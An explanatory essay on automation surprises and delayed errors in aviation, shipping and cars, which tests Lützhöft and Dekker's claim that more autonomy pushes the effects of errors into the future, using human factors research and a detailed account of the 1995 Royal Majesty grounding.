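# Automation surprises and delayed errors: how more autonomy can reduce the chance to recover

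## What the claim says, and the terms it uses

Automation is the use of a machine to do all or part of a task that a person did or could do. Autopilots steer ships and aircraft, control systems regulate chemical plants, and many cars keep their distance from the traffic ahead. The people responsible for such systems spend much of their time supervising them. They set targets, watch displays and take over when something goes wrong. Since about 1980, researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have been describing a side effect of this arrangement. The system does something its operators did not expect, often because of something that happened minutes or hours earlier. The researchers call this an automation surprise.

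*On Your Watch* (Lützhöft and Dekker, 2002) rejects the reasoning that automation prevents human error because people can't make mistakes in a task they no longer perform. One reason for automating was to reduce human error, which investigators blamed for more than half of aircraft accidents, according to *Flight-Deck Automation* (Wiener and Curry, 1980). *On Your Watch* reconstructs the 1995 grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* and draws a general conclusion from it.

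### The claim in three parts

They wrote in their closing section that automation changes the nature of human error but does not eliminate it. The greater a machine's autonomy, meaning how long and how far it acts without new instructions from a person, "the more the consequences of error get displaced into the future", which further reduces the chances of recovery.

The claim has three parts, which can be tested separately against the evidence. The first is that automation changes the kinds of errors people make, with more mistakes in setting up a system or understanding what it is doing, and perhaps fewer slips at the controls. The second is that the consequences of an error come later, and the third is that recovery becomes harder.

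Each of these can be true without the others. A new kind of error might be obvious at once. Harm might arrive later and yet be easier to prevent, because the extra hours give a colleague or a warning device the chance to catch the mistake. Delay makes recovery harder only if the mistake goes unnoticed in the meantime, so the length of the delay alone doesn't show whether recovery is harder. The claim about timing is that more autonomy brings more delay. Establishing that requires comparing systems with more autonomy to systems with less, because a single accident can't show it, however well someone reconstructs it.

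Lützhöft and Dekker also made a stronger statement in the same passage, that adding automation to reduce the influence of human weaknesses does not work. This does not follow from the other three statements. A fleet could be safer overall after automation because it had far fewer errors, even if the remaining ones took longer to surface and were harder to correct. Accident rates are direct evidence about the stronger statement but only indirect evidence about the other three.

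### The terms, with a car as the example

Adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and keeps a gap to the vehicle in front, illustrates these terms. Suppose a driver on a motorway sets it to 120 km/h, then catches up with a lorry doing 85, and the car slows to follow it. A quarter of an hour later the driver takes an exit while the lorry carries straight on. The sensor detects an empty road, and the car accelerates towards 120 on a curving slip road. The driver has forgotten the setting, and nothing in the car has broken.

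The system's autonomy in this case is the quarter of an hour it ran without a new instruction. Its authority is how much it may control, including whether it can override the person. Here it controlled the throttle and some of the braking, and the driver could always override it by braking. Autonomy and authority vary independently. An airliner's ground proximity warning system, which sounds an alarm when the aircraft is in danger of hitting terrain, runs for the whole flight but has no authority over the controls. Wiener and Curry counted such devices as automation too, because they do monitoring that a pilot would otherwise do. An aircraft can have a lot of automatic control and little automatic monitoring, or the reverse.

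A mode is a setting that determines how a system responds to a given input or situation. For example, tapping the button that raises the cruise control's set speed makes the car go faster on an open road, but has no visible effect while the car is following a lorry. A mode error is an action that suits one mode but is carried out in another. The driver on the slip road took no action at all. The system switched from following to speeding up by itself when the lorry left the car's path.

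The automation surprise comes when the driver feels the car accelerate. Lützhöft and Dekker placed the surprise at the moment when the system starts to behave strangely, which may be long after the underlying event. It can also concern something the system fails to do. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, gave the example of an airliner that flies past the point where it should have begun its descent. They concluded that surprises are most likely when the system acts without an instruction immediately beforehand, its operator has gaps in understanding how it works, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. The slip-road case meets all three conditions if the driver had never considered what would happen once the lorry was gone and the only reminder of the setting was a small figure on the dashboard.

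With an ordinary accelerator pedal, a driver who asks for too much speed gets it within a second or so and eases off. With the cruise control, the same request had no effect for the fifteen minutes the car was behind a lorry, then took effect on a bend, where the driver could still brake. This example illustrates how the claim could be true, but doesn't show that it is.

Barshi (2024), who studies skilled performance at NASA, distinguishes three positions in *In, On, and Out of the Loop*. A person with direct control is "in the loop". A person with no control or no feedback is "out of the loop", like the owner of a coffee maker who sets the timer and goes to bed. The difficult position is "on the loop", where the person supervises and has to be ready to step in. Barshi borrows from Dekker and Woods the phrase "strong, silent, and wrong" for automation that can do harm and gives no sign that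 it is about to. On this view, designers cannot rule out errors by the automation, but they can make it less silent.

### Early doubts on the flight deck

Earl Wiener of the University of Miami and Renwick Curry of NASA wrote when microprocessors had made it feasible to automate much of what pilots did by hand. They said the question was now whether a function should be automated, rather than whether it could be. They thought the answer was sometimes yes. After the US Congress required ground proximity warnings in 1974, accidents in which airliners flew into terrain fell dramatically, and Wiener and Curry judged the device a clear success despite its false alarms. But they doubted that automation could eliminate human error.

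One of their incidents fits the pattern that Lützhöft and Dekker later described. Before departing from an airport in the southern hemisphere, a crew entered a northern latitude as the starting position in their inertial navigation system, which works out an aircraft's position from its movements. A pilot steering by hand could hardly have made this error. Neither the crew nor the equipment detected it until after takeoff, and because nobody could reset the system in flight, the aircraft had to turn back.

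Wiener and Curry also complained that autopilots failed too "gracefully". A Pan American Boeing 707 was cruising at 36,000 feet over the Atlantic when its autopilot disengaged so gently that the crew did not react until the aircraft was in a steep spiral. The aircraft lost 30,000 feet before they regained control. Wiener and Curry described such incidents only briefly, and admitted that in several they could not tell how much the hardware was at fault and how much the crew's setup was.

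### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, made the most influential statement of the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She took most of her material from the process industries, where operators oversee continuous production from a control room. She used "irony" to mean a combination of circumstances that produces the opposite of what one might expect. A designer who regards operators as unreliable automates as much as possible, which leaves the operators with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. In practice, they have to monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails.

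When an automatic system does the routine work, people lose the practice that work gave them. Bainbridge traced the effects on several kinds of skill. Manual control suffers first. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, in a few well-timed actions, while a novice overshoots and swings back and forth around the target. This timing fades without use, so an experienced operator who has spent a long period monitoring may have become a novice again. If the readings swing after the operator takes over, he cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or his own corrections are the cause.

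Knowledge also fades without use. People retrieve what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Operators also need time to build a picture of the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive in the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who suddenly has to take over from an automatic controller doesn't have that time. A takeover also usually means that something is wrong, so the operator needs more skill than usual despite having had less practice. She suspected that the first generation of automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that their successors would not have those skills.

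Having a person monitor the automation does not solve the problem. Laboratory work on vigilance found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Alarms can detect problems, but someone has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators write down the readings does not help much, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Using cheap, untrained monitors does not work either. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates Bainbridge's point that unskilled monitors would not know what they were looking at and would be useless if they had to take over.

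An automatic controller may also delay the discovery of a developing fault by compensating for it, and so "camouflage" it until the trend is beyond control. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. These difficulties lead to her last irony, which is that the most successful automatic systems, those that rarely need a person to step in, may require the greatest investment in training people.

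Bainbridge's paper built its argument on other people's studies, and some steps had stronger evidence than others. The evidence on vigilance was decades old and well known. There was less evidence that working professionals lose their skills. Wiener and Curry had heard from flight instructors that copilots from highly automated jets flew noticeably less well by hand, and one training manager had doubled the en-route training for such pilots. But as of 1980, no accident or incident report had listed lost proficiency as a contributing factor. Bainbridge did not oppose automation. Where a failure develops within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. She also cited an experiment in which people controlled a single simple process better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator.

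### How "automation surprise" got its name

Airline pilots made the problem familiar through the questions they asked about automation. Wiener (1989), in *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft*, followed crews at two US airlines for three years as they flew the Boeing 757, then an unusually automated aircraft. The crews were generally enthusiastic about the aircraft but had mixed feelings about how the automation affected their workload and errors. Wiener often cited three questions from this period as the most common on an automated flight deck: what is it doing now, why is it doing that, and what will it do next? A decade later, Hutchins, Holder and Hayward (1999), in *Pilot Attitudes Toward Automation*, put many of the same survey items to pilots at another airline. The 562 usable replies closely matched Wiener's and were if anything slightly more favourable,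 though only about a fifth of the pilots had answered.

Nadine Sarter and David Woods, then at Ohio State University, added a fourth question: how in the world did we get into that mode? Their best-known paper on it appeared in 1995, and an early version is in their 1993 NASA report, *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*. Older work on mode errors dealt with devices such as word processors, which change mode only when the user does something. A flight management system, the computer that can guide an airliner along a programmed route, also changes mode by itself, for instance when the aircraft reaches a set altitude. Pilots therefore need what Sarter and Woods called mode awareness, the ability to track and anticipate an automated system's behaviour.

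The same report already uses "automation surprises" for episodes the researchers had collected from experienced airline pilots. Sarter, Woods and Billings made it the title of their handbook chapter *Automation surprises* (1997), which later authors usually credit for the term.

Sarter and Woods had already observed that more capable automation lengthens the time between a pilot's input and feedback on its result, which makes errors harder to detect and recover from. Five years later, Woods and Sarter warned that crews who discover a problem only from the aircraft's movements may have too little time left to recover, though they also reported that most such breakdowns in everyday flying had no significant consequences. Lützhöft and Dekker turned these observations into a general rule about autonomy and extended it from the cockpit to the ship's bridge.

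Researchers still disagree about what a surprise is evidence of. Dekker (2019), in *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century*, distinguishes two approaches. One is to judge the individual operator's thinking against a norm. The other is to treat understanding as something that people and equipment produce together, and ask how the situation made sense to the people in it. *On Your Watch* takes the second approach, and a reader who prefers the first may see careless monitoring where it describes a display that nobody had reason to look at twice.

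Different kinds of evidence are useful for testing different parts of the claim. Theory has to explain how more autonomy would delay the effects of an error. Accident reports from sea and air can show when the error entered, when anyone noticed it and how much time was left, but not how often the same error ended harmlessly. In cases since 2023 where ships and aircraft received false satellite positions, the relevant facts are who noticed and how. Simulator experiments can vary the automation while holding other things constant, so they can test whether more of it makes people slower to catch a failure. Surveys and incident reports indicate how common surprises are, and accident rates indicate whether highly automated fleets are safer despite them. Trials of remedies can establish whether clearer feedback, training or an automatic rescue restores the chance to recover. The records of AI agents,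 systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little or no human input in between, bear on whether the pattern holds outside vehicles and industrial plants.

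## Theory: how automation changes errors and delays their effects

A helmsman steering by hand may turn the wheel too far or the wrong way, but he sees the bow swing. An autopilot mostly eliminates those slips. The officer instead has to choose a mode, enter a course or route, and notice when the ship does something else. He can get any of these wrong without seeing the bow move at the time.

*Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994), a book on how computers shape people's mistakes, describes how automation changes mode errors. Each mode of a modern autopilot can run through a long sequence unattended, so the operator can go wrong by failing to step in as well as by pressing the wrong button. Keeping track of modes also takes memory and attention. Modes change more slowly than the rest of the work, so operators get no regular reminder from the work to check them.

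The book's example of a data-entry error is the Strasbourg air accident of 1992. The pilot appears to have entered the digits he intended, 33 for a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, while the automation was in a mode that treated them as a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute.

The aircraft that crashed at Bangalore in 1990 was in "open descent", a mode its pilot may never have chosen. In this mode the aircraft controls its speed by raising or lowering its nose, and here the engines were at idle. There were at least five ways to enter the mode, three of them without explicitly choosing it. One was to select a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target, and the pilot may not have known he was that close. The crew discovered what had happened ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

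Automation can delay the effect of a mistake by minutes or hours in at least three ways. It can store a wrong instruction, absorb a growing disturbance, or feed the same false data to the controller and to the checks on it.

### Instructions that wait

Suppose a navigator enters a twelve-leg route before leaving port and gets the eleventh turning point wrong. The computer accepts the figure, and the ship follows ten correct legs over two days before heading for the wrong place. An officer who gave each course to a helmsman could have made the same mistake, but he would have made it just before it took effect. The automation need not make the error more likely, but in this case it adds two days between the error and its effect.

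The most direct link between autonomy and delay is the length of the plan a system can follow without new instructions. A wrong instruction can't stay dormant for longer than the plan that contains it, so a longer plan allows a longer delay. The delay isn't always long, since the navigator might equally have got the first turning point wrong, and that error would have taken effect early.

The wrong figure stays in the computer during those two days, and a colleague can find it by comparing the route with the chart. Checklists and cross-checks exist partly to catch such errors. For *Designing a Better Error Trap*, an article in the Flight Safety Foundation's magazine, Berman and Dismukes (2010) observed 60 flights by three airlines and recorded the crews' deviations in control, navigation, communication and planning. They concluded that checklists and monitoring are less effective than people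 generally assume. A brief check can easily miss a wrong number. In the article's opening scene, for example, a captain answers the checklist item on cabin pressure by looking at one selector and saying "Set".

### Disturbances that the automation absorbs

Bainbridge's point that an automatic controller can hide a developing fault also applies to autopilots. Suppose ice builds up on one wing and starts to roll the aircraft. The autopilot applies a little opposite control and the wings stay level. As more ice forms, the autopilot applies more control, and the flight still looks normal. The sign of trouble is the amount of control the autopilot is applying, which the crew may have no reason to check. Eventually the autopilot can apply no more, the aircraft rolls, and the pilot takes over just when the aircraft needs a large and unfamiliar correction. Woods and Sarter call this a bumpy transfer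 of control. They point out that if a human copilot had to work harder and harder to stay on target, the copilot would mention it or the captain would notice.

Woods calls this pattern decompensation. *Basic Patterns in How Adaptive Systems Fail* (Woods and Branlat) defines it as a system exhausting its capacity to adapt as disturbances cascade. Its examples come from urban firefighting and crisis management, so the idea applies beyond autopilots. Decompensation is dangerous partly because it happens suddenly. *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2016) describes systems whose ability to respond runs down as demands on them grow, until they risk a sudden collapse in performance.

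A stronger autopilot can delay the visible effects of a growing disturbance for longer. If the autopilot can supply 20 units of correction and the disturbance grows by one unit a minute, the flight looks normal for twenty minutes. The length of this quiet period is the autopilot's capacity divided by the disturbance's growth rate, so doubling the capacity doubles both the quiet period and the load the pilot must take over when it ends. However, a disturbance that peaks at 15 units never requires the pilot to take over. A stronger autopilot therefore leads to fewer takeovers, but the remaining ones are worse. In this example, the delay depends on the autopilot's authority (how much correction it can apply) at least as much as on its autonomy.

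A re-analysis of eighteen aviation incidents and accidents by Rayo and colleagues provides some evidence that this happens in real aircraft. Woods (2025) lists their findings in a set of lecture slides, *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*. They found that an automatic system that compensates for another's misbehaviour can put the aircraft into unusual states from which crews find it even harder to recover. They also found that one automatic system can hide another's misbehaviour or wrong settings. Like other accident evidence, the eighteen cases can't show how often such compensation ends harmlessly.

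### Checks that share a false source

An autopilot that steers by a false position keeps that position on the planned track. The display then shows the ship on its track, while the real ship is off it by the amount of the error. More precise steering gives the crew less reason to suspect a problem, because the displayed position strays less from the track.

A second source of data should expose this, but only if it is independent of the first. The *Royal Majesty*'s autopilot estimated the ship's position from its compass and speed log, and an alarm would sound if this estimate differed too much from the position supplied by the satellite receiver. Lützhöft and Dekker explain that the autopilot regularly reset the starting point of its estimate to the receiver's position. The receiver had lost its satellites and was also estimating from the compass and log, so the two positions agreed and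 the alarm did not sound.

Rayo and colleagues found the same weakness in aviation, where complex automation can hide connections between its parts, so that backups designers meant to be separate fail together. Such an error continues until someone checks the data against an independent source or the ship hits something.

### The condition for recovery

Whether a crew can recover depends on three lengths of time. Let D be the detection time, from the error's entry into the system to the moment when someone notices it. Let C be the time needed to correct the error, including working out what is wrong, taking control and waiting for the ship or aircraft to respond. Let L be the time from the error's entry to the last moment at which a completed correction still prevents harm. The crew can recover if

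D + C ≤ L

The recovery window is L − D, so the condition requires the window to be at least as long as the correction.

A longer delay before harm usually helps recovery, because it increases L. *Behind Human Error* recommends that designers leave a recovery window before a mode error has bad consequences, and make the operator's actions reversible. But the longer wait for feedback that Sarter and Woods observed increases D, which leaves less time to recover. More autonomy may well increase both L and D, and it makes recovery harder only if D and C together grow by more than L.

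A hypothetical ship drifts off its track at 1 nautical mile an hour towards a shoal 16 miles to the side, so it will run aground after 16 hours. Confirming the position and turning away takes half an hour, so someone has to notice the drift within 15.5 hours. Once an hour, an officer makes a check that does not use the autopilot's position data, such as measuring the depth or taking a bearing on a lighthouse. Each check independently has a 20% chance of revealing the drift. The officer can make 15 checks in time, and the chance that none of them reveals it is 0.8 to the 15th power, or about 3.5%.

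The table adds two ships that drift faster. Its last column assumes that every check reads the same false position as the autopilot.

| Drift (nautical miles an hour) | Hours until grounding | Checks made in time | Chance that all miss, if independent | Chance that all miss, if they share the false source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 15 | 3.5% | 100% |
| 2 | 8 | 7 | 21% | 100% |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 51% | 100% |

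With independent checks, the slowest drift is by far the safest, because the crew has more chances to catch it. If the checks rely on the same false source, the first clue is surf ten minutes ahead. The correction takes thirty minutes, so it comes twenty minutes too late whether the ship has drifted for four hours or sixteen.

Crews and designers may not know whether the checks share a source. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that they do. The chance that all fifteen miss the slow drift then rises from 3.5% to 13%. Most of that 13% comes from the possible shared source, and more checks of the same kind would barely reduce that part.

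The 20% is an assumption, and the real chance of success would vary between checks. Later checks have a larger drift to find, so they should succeed more often, but an officer who has found nothing wrong ten times may look less carefully the eleventh time. The review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* describes a similar problem, the "automation conundrum", in which more reliable automation makes its supervisor less likely to notice critical information and intervene effectively. If long experience of a reliable autopilot cut the chance of success from 20% to 5% per check, fifteen independent checks would all miss the drift 46% of the time. Experimenters also predict a "lumberjack effect", in which a higher degree of automation leads to a worse fall in performance when the automation fails.

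Delay itself does harm when the deviation grows or options disappear. An aircraft on the wrong heading burns fuel and flies away from airports where it could have landed, so the last chance for a useful correction may come long before the crash. Correcting the error can also take longer. After fifteen hours of drift, a ship's officer may have to work out where the ship is before deciding which way to turn, and the colleague who entered the route may be asleep.

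Woods and Sarter describe another reason corrections take longer late in a sequence, which they call the escalation principle. As trouble grows or events speed up, people have more information to gather and more to tell each other. If the automation is awkward to use, managing it adds work when they have the least time.

### Strong, silent and difficult to direct

In interviews, pilots and instructors told Woods and Sarter that the automation was strong, sometimes silent, and hard to direct when time was short. Dekker and Woods developed this description into a general account of how systems with high autonomy and authority go wrong. Barshi took the phrase "strong, silent, and wrong" from them.

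Their account starts from the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1950 warning about literal-minded machines. Woods explains that such a machine can't detect whether its model of the world matches the real one, so it may take actions that are right for the model but harmful in reality. The cruise control on the slip road was literal-minded in this sense because it sped up, which would have been correct on an empty motorway.

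Strong automation has a lot of authority, which the crew may not have given it. Designers decide, for example, whether an airliner's protection system may override its pilots when its data indicate the aircraft is about to leave safe limits. Silent automation has low observability, meaning people cannot easily see what it is doing, why, or what it will do next. Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, blamed the harm on inappropriate feedback of this kind rather than on too much automation.

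Directability is how easily a person can redirect a system without switching it off. Woods and Sarter criticised designs that offer only full automation or full manual control. Under such designs, a person who sees the automation going wrong must take over the whole task without the computer's help while the situation is getting worse. Woods and Sarter also heard about pilots who did the opposite, spending too long trying to get an automatic mode to do what they had programmed when they could have switched to a more direct method.

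Each of these properties affects whether the crew has enough time to recover. Crews take longer to detect errors when automation is silent, and longer to correct them when it is hard to direct. Strong automation can also leave less time for correction, because a system with more authority can do damage faster and may counteract what the crew does. It can therefore prevent recovery even without a long delay, as on the Boeing 737 MAX, where an automatic system repeatedly pushed the nose down because of one faulty sensor. This account is broader than Lützhöft and Dekker's rule about delay because it covers both errors that high autonomy can hide for hours and errors that high authority can make dangerous within minutes.

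One objection is that each such accident is an ordinary design fault that engineers can fix, for example by adding a second sensor. Dekker and Woods reply that the gap between a machine's model and the world is a general risk, which will appear somewhere else once engineers have fixed the last case. The objection is convincing for any single accident, where investigators can point to the missing sensor. But fixing each fault is a weaker policy for preventing the next accident, because a backup protects only against problems caused by connections that its designer knew about. Dekker and Woods's argument does not show, however, how often such gaps cause harm, or whether they do so more often than the automation prevents human errors.

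### "Going sour" accidents

A long delay also gives people time to build on a mistake. Woods and Sarter call this pattern a "going sour" accident, an idea that came from studies of incidents in operating theatres. A seemingly minor event starts the trouble, and the crew could still recover. Wrong actions, omissions and misunderstandings between people and machines then steadily worsen the situation, until the crew and the automation have together made it dangerous. Several such crashes are usually called controlled flight into terrain, but Woods and Sarter thought "managed flight into terrain" described some of them better, because the automation was handling the aircraft while the crew supervised.

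They said these accidents are rare because skilled people usually stop the sequence, and because it becomes dangerous only when several things go wrong together, such as fatigue, poor crew coordination, an unusual situation and a late handover from the automation. In 1998 they were concerned that the pattern made up a significant part of the remaining risk in aviation, but said only future data could show whether that part was growing.

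Their test for recognising the pattern is weak. An incident qualifies if reviewers, looking back, remark that all the necessary data were available and ask why nobody put them together. Reviewers could say this about many accidents, including some that involved no automation. Showing that automation makes the pattern more common would require a definition that does not depend on hindsight and a count of cases on more and less automated aircraft.

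### What would refute the theory

Observability has a similar problem. Whenever a crew misses an indication, a defender of the theory can say it was not observable. Lützhöft and Dekker propose testing whether an indication helps people see something they did not expect. This test is useful as evidence only if it is done before the accident, with operators who don't know what is about to go wrong. Otherwise the theory can explain a missed warning and a noticed one equally well.

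A fair experiment would plant the same error in systems that differ in autonomy and measure how long crews took to notice and correct it, and how much time they had left. Lützhöft and Dekker's rule would be wrong if, over a range of realistic tasks, crews with the more autonomous systems had at least as much time left as the others. It would also be wrong if the errors took effect no later on the more autonomous systems.

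Woods and Sarter claimed more cautiously that more autonomy and authority lead to surprises unless observability also increases. A highly autonomous system with excellent feedback, whose crews reliably caught errors in time, would count against Lützhöft and Dekker's rule as worded, but not against Woods and Sarter's. An experiment would refute their claim if it increased autonomy without changing the feedback and found no increase in surprises.

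The explanations for delay need their own tests. If pilots noticed a growing disturbance as early with the autopilot on as when flying by hand, the autopilot would not be masking it. If crews with a truly independent source of position data detected a false position no sooner than crews without one, shared data would not explain the delay in noticing it.

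## Accident reports at sea: the Royal Majesty and later groundings

Lützhöft and Dekker drew their rule about delay from a single voyage. The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left St George's, Bermuda, for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people aboard. At 22:25 the next evening it ran onto a shoal about 10 nautical miles east of Nantucket Island, 17 miles from where its officers thought they were. Nobody was hurt, but repairs and lost revenue cost about $7 million. The fullest account is the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), which draws on sworn testimony from the officers.

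### How the satellite signal disappeared unnoticed

The ship found its position with a satellite receiver. The antenna cable ran unsecured across the roof of the bridge, where people occasionally walked. At 12:52, less than an hour into the voyage, the cable slipped far enough out of its connector that the receiver lost the satellites. The signal returned briefly at 13:09 but was lost for good by 13:12. The NTSB could not establish whether someone had tripped over the cable, damaged it during maintenance, or neither. Lützhöft and Dekker suggest that a crew member lowering flags after departure may have caught it.

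The receiver switched by itself to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, heading and speed. The estimate did not allow for the wind and current pushing the ship sideways.

The receiver signalled the change in four ways. It chirped for a second or less, about as loudly as a wristwatch alarm. It displayed the abbreviations SOL and DR, in characters about a sixth of the size of the position figures. It marked the data it sent to other equipment as invalid. It closed a switch that could have set off a loud external alarm, but the installers had not connected one. The receiver stood on a chart table behind the officers' main console. The watch officers all knew what the abbreviations meant but testified that they had not seen them. Lützhöft and Dekker argue that officers who checked the receiver for a position saw only the position, because that was all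 they expected to find there.

The autopilot accepted the estimates because the companies that made it and the receiver had made different assumptions. The industry's data standard had labels for the positioning system in use, but none for dead reckoning. Raytheon, which made the receiver, therefore kept the label for satellite data and relied on the separate marking that the data was invalid. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, expected a receiver without satellites to send blank fields or repeat its last position, so it did not program the autopilot to read the marking.

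If the receiver had kept sending the same position, the autopilot's position alarm would have sounded, probably within half a minute at the ship's speed. In tests after the accident, the receiver repeated its last position when it lost its compass and speed data as well as the satellites. The feature that let it keep working without satellites therefore prevented the alarm from sounding. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, and a simpler receiver without this feature would have come closer to that.

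### Two alarms that depended on one source

The position alarm was set to sound if the receiver's and autopilot's positions differed by 200 metres, but both were now estimating position from the same compass and speed log. Neither estimate accounted for wind or current, so the difference stayed at zero even when the ship was 17 miles off its track.

A second alarm was meant to sound if the ship strayed more than 200 metres from its planned track. It did not sound because it also used the receiver's position, which the autopilot was steering to keep on the track.

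The crew's experience gave them reason to take a quiet alarm as a sign of good position data. Until February 1995, the ship's structure sometimes blocked the antenna's view of the satellites for a few minutes. The reported position then jumped about, along with the map on the radar screen, and the position alarm usually sounded. The officers called this "chopping". Moving the antenna largely fixed the problem, but by then they had learned to expect a jumping map and an alarm when the satellite data was bad. On this voyage the map was steady and the alarm was quiet. The NTSB called their reliance on the alarm a primary/backup inversion, Wiener and Curry's term for treating a backup warning as the main check.

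The bridge held other evidence of the failure. A printer against the rear wall logged the ship's course from the receiver's data. For more than 33 hours the logged course alternated between 197° and 000°, while the ship was steering about 336°. Investigators later used this log to date the failure, but the officers had no particular reason to read it during the voyage.

Throughout the voyage, the autopilot also received positions from Loran-C, a radio navigation system with transmitters on land. However, it used only the source the crew had selected and could not compare the two. The NTSB thought that comparing them automatically, with an alarm if they differed, might have prevented the grounding. This would have added automation, but for monitoring.

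### Half a mile an hour

From the first loss of signal to the grounding took 33 hours and 33 minutes. A drift of 17 nautical miles over that time averages

17 ÷ 33.5 ≈ 0.5 nautical miles an hour.

On the second day the ship was making about 14 knots, so a sideways drift of half a knot shifted its path by only about two degrees. The NTSB estimated that the wind could have produced a current carrying the ship west-southwest at 0.32 knots. Over the whole period, that current would account for about 11 miles of the 17-mile error. Wind pushing on the ship's tall sides would have added to the drift.

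The officers plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, as the master required. They took each position from the satellite receiver, so the marks stayed on the planned track even as the ship drifted off it. A company circular called for position checks at least every 30 minutes but did not specify how to make them. Plotting twice as often from the same receiver would not have revealed the drift.

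The Loran-C receiver could have shown the error, and it gave the correct position at the site of the grounding. The chief officer testified that he compared the two receivers at 17:00 and 18:00 on the second day and found their positions about a mile apart. This is hard to believe, because at the average rate of drift the ship would already have been about 14 miles off its track at 17:00. The NTSB found no sign that the Loran-C had malfunctioned, and concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two systems.

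Lützhöft and Dekker reply that comparing two sets of coordinates without plotting them takes considerable mental effort. That would explain why an officer missed a difference of a mile or two, but by that evening the two longitudes should have differed by more than a quarter of a degree, which is visible without plotting.

### The last three hours

The crew's best chances came as the ship approached land. The table gives the time left before the grounding at each one.

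| Time on 10 June | What could have revealed the error | What the crew did | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19:20 | A buoy passes to port, seen only on radar | The chief officer takes it for the first buoy of the Boston traffic lanes | 3 h 5 min |
| About 20:30 | Lookouts report a yellow light, then high red lights | The second officer acknowledges the reports but does not act | 1 h 55 min |
| 20:42 to 20:46 | Fishing vessels call a "cruise boat" by radio | The bridge does not reply | About 1 h 40 min |
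| About 21:20 | The second buoy of the traffic lanes does not appear | The second officer assumes the radar has missed it | 1 h 5 min |
| About 21:45 | The master telephones to ask about that buoy | The second officer says he has seen it | 40 min |
| Between 22:10 and 22:20 | A lookout reports blue and white water ahead | The second officer acknowledges the report but does not act | 5 to 15 min |
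| 22:20 | The ship veers unexpectedly | The second officer steers by hand, and the master runs to the bridge | 5 min |

The buoy at 19:20 was probably one that marks a wreck. It lay 15 miles west-southwest (248°) of the buoy the chief officer was expecting. By then the ship had drifted about 15 miles in roughly the same direction, at half a mile an hour, so the wrong buoy appeared on the radar at the time, bearing and distance he had predicted for the right one. The drift was almost at right angles to the ship's course, so the ship was neither early nor late. Glare from the setting sun prevented the chief officer from identifying the buoy by eye.

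The NTSB considered the match a probable coincidence. The match shows a limit of independent checks, because the buoy did not depend on the satellite receiver and still appeared to confirm the false position. Lützhöft and Dekker think the chief officer probably believed he had checked his position by two independent means. At the change of watch, he did not tell the second officer that he had identified the buoy only by radar.

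Two Portuguese-speaking fishing crews noticed the error. One fisherman said he had been watching the ship for half an hour, and the other replied that it was "very wrong". Their calls in English gave the ship's position but did not mention danger. The second officer believed he was about 17 miles from that position, and the NTSB thought it reasonable that he did not respond. Someone cut into the fishermen's conversation to ask them to change channel. A company spokesperson later said this may have been the second officer, but the NTSB could not confirm it.

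The depth alarm could have given a warning that was harder to explain away. The officers normally set it to sound when there was less than 3 metres of water under the keel. In port they set it to zero to stop it sounding continuously, and on this voyage it was still at zero. At the usual setting, it would have sounded several times, starting perhaps 40 minutes before the grounding.

Forty minutes would probably have been enough to correct the course. When the ship veered at 22:20, the master ran to the bridge, turned on a second radar, saw Nantucket less than 10 miles away, checked the chart and ordered a hard turn to starboard. This took no more than five minutes, but the ship ran aground before the helmsman could respond. In terms of the recovery condition, detection used up nearly all of the 33 hours and left too little time for even a short correction.

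### Blame and explanation

The NTSB's statement of probable cause lists four factors: the officers' overreliance on the automation, the company's failure to train them, deficiencies in the design and procedures of the bridge system, and the second officer's failure to act on several cues. Much of the NTSB's analysis concerns what a careful officer should have done, such as confirming buoys by eye, using more than one source of position, and calling the master when a buoy did not appear.

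Lützhöft and Dekker ask instead why each action made sense to the crew at the time. The second officer halved the radar's range to 6 miles soon after taking over. This is normal practice near a coast because it shows nearby dangers more clearly, but it also kept Nantucket off the screen. The master visited the bridge several times, looked at the same map as everyone else and left satisfied, which the officers may have taken as approval. To the second officer, the missing buoy was one small oddity on an otherwise normal night.

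The two accounts are closer than Lützhöft and Dekker suggest. They describe the board as explaining the accident chiefly by motivation, as though the officers had not tried hard enough. But the board also wrote that the ship probably would not have grounded if the automation had been properly implemented and integrated with its operators. It addressed recommendations to both manufacturers and to the bodies that set data standards. It noted that none of the officers had served on a ship with an integrated bridge before, and that the company had not bought the manufacturer's training course. The autopilot's manual contained a warning that a navigator overseeing a faultless system might lose interest, and a proposal to automate the supervision as the next step.

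Lützhöft and Dekker's account is most convincing for the ocean crossing, when the sea was empty and all the console readings were consistent, and less convincing for the last two hours. They write that the crew did not overlook any warnings because "there were no warnings". However, lookouts had reported unexpected lights, and the bridge procedures required officers to call the master if a navigation mark failed to appear.

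The second officer also told the master that he had seen a buoy when he had not. Lützhöft and Dekker suggest that, for him, reporting the buoy may have meant saying that the ship had passed the buoy's position. This may explain why he felt safe giving the answer. But the master had asked so he could check the ship's progress against something outside the display, and the false answer deprived him of that check.

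### What the autopilot contributed to the delay

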